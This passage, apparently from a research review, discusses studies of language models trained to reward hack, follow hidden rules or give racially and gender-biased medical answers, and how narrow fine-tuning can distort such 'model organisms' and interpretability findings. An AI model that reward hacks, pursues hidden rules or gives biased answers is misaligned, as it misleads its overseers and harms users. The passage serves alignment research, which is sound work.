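The documents did shape later training as intended when there was no earlier link to overcome. Jose and Stastny trained another copy of Llama on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Only the model that had both read these documents and learned to cheat judged actions by their consequences substantially more often on a set of ethical questions. This repeats the pattern of the owls and acacias in a larger model, with reinforcement learning as the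 second stage.

### Do deliberately trained models resemble ordinary ones?

Researchers often use the term "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse, for a model deliberately trained to have some trait. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that such models can lose much of what makes them worth studying. They examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. The models followed their rules, but they were worse at conversation, and a classifier could easily tell their reasoning on unrelated problems from the original model's. New models trained on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, instead of demonstrations, avoided much of this damage.

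Damage of this kind may affect what researchers find inside a model. In a second collection, of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words revealed the trained behaviour more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The relationship was less consistent in models that the researchers themselves trained to give biased medical answers. The tool revealed more of a racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less of a gender bias in models that were better at conversation. These are correlations, so they do not show that repairing a model would change what the tools find.

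The main concern with the studies of documents is that narrow training, which can leave a subject active in nearly all contexts, may make a link look stronger or easier to activate than it would be in ordinary use. Hahm and colleagues took some precautions in the first stage, and Qwen's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by at most about two percentage points. But in the second stage they trained only on examples of one trait, and they did not report the same tests afterwards. Mixing in ordinary conversations might help, although in the medical models it made the reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons.

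Wang, Bau and Wallace had more success when they moved the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones. In one medical model, reducing the change by a fifth restored some of the lost accuracy and left the bias about as strong. It would be easy to make the same adjustment to the second stage of the owl experiment. If the acacias then disappeared while the owls remained, the link between them might depend on unusually strong training.

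The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary case, because it used web text that nobody wrote to give a model a trait. Removing real discussion of AI from that text made misaligned choices less common. However, the filtered model had also learned less about AI, and may have been less likely to recognise what an AI system could gain from the misaligned option.
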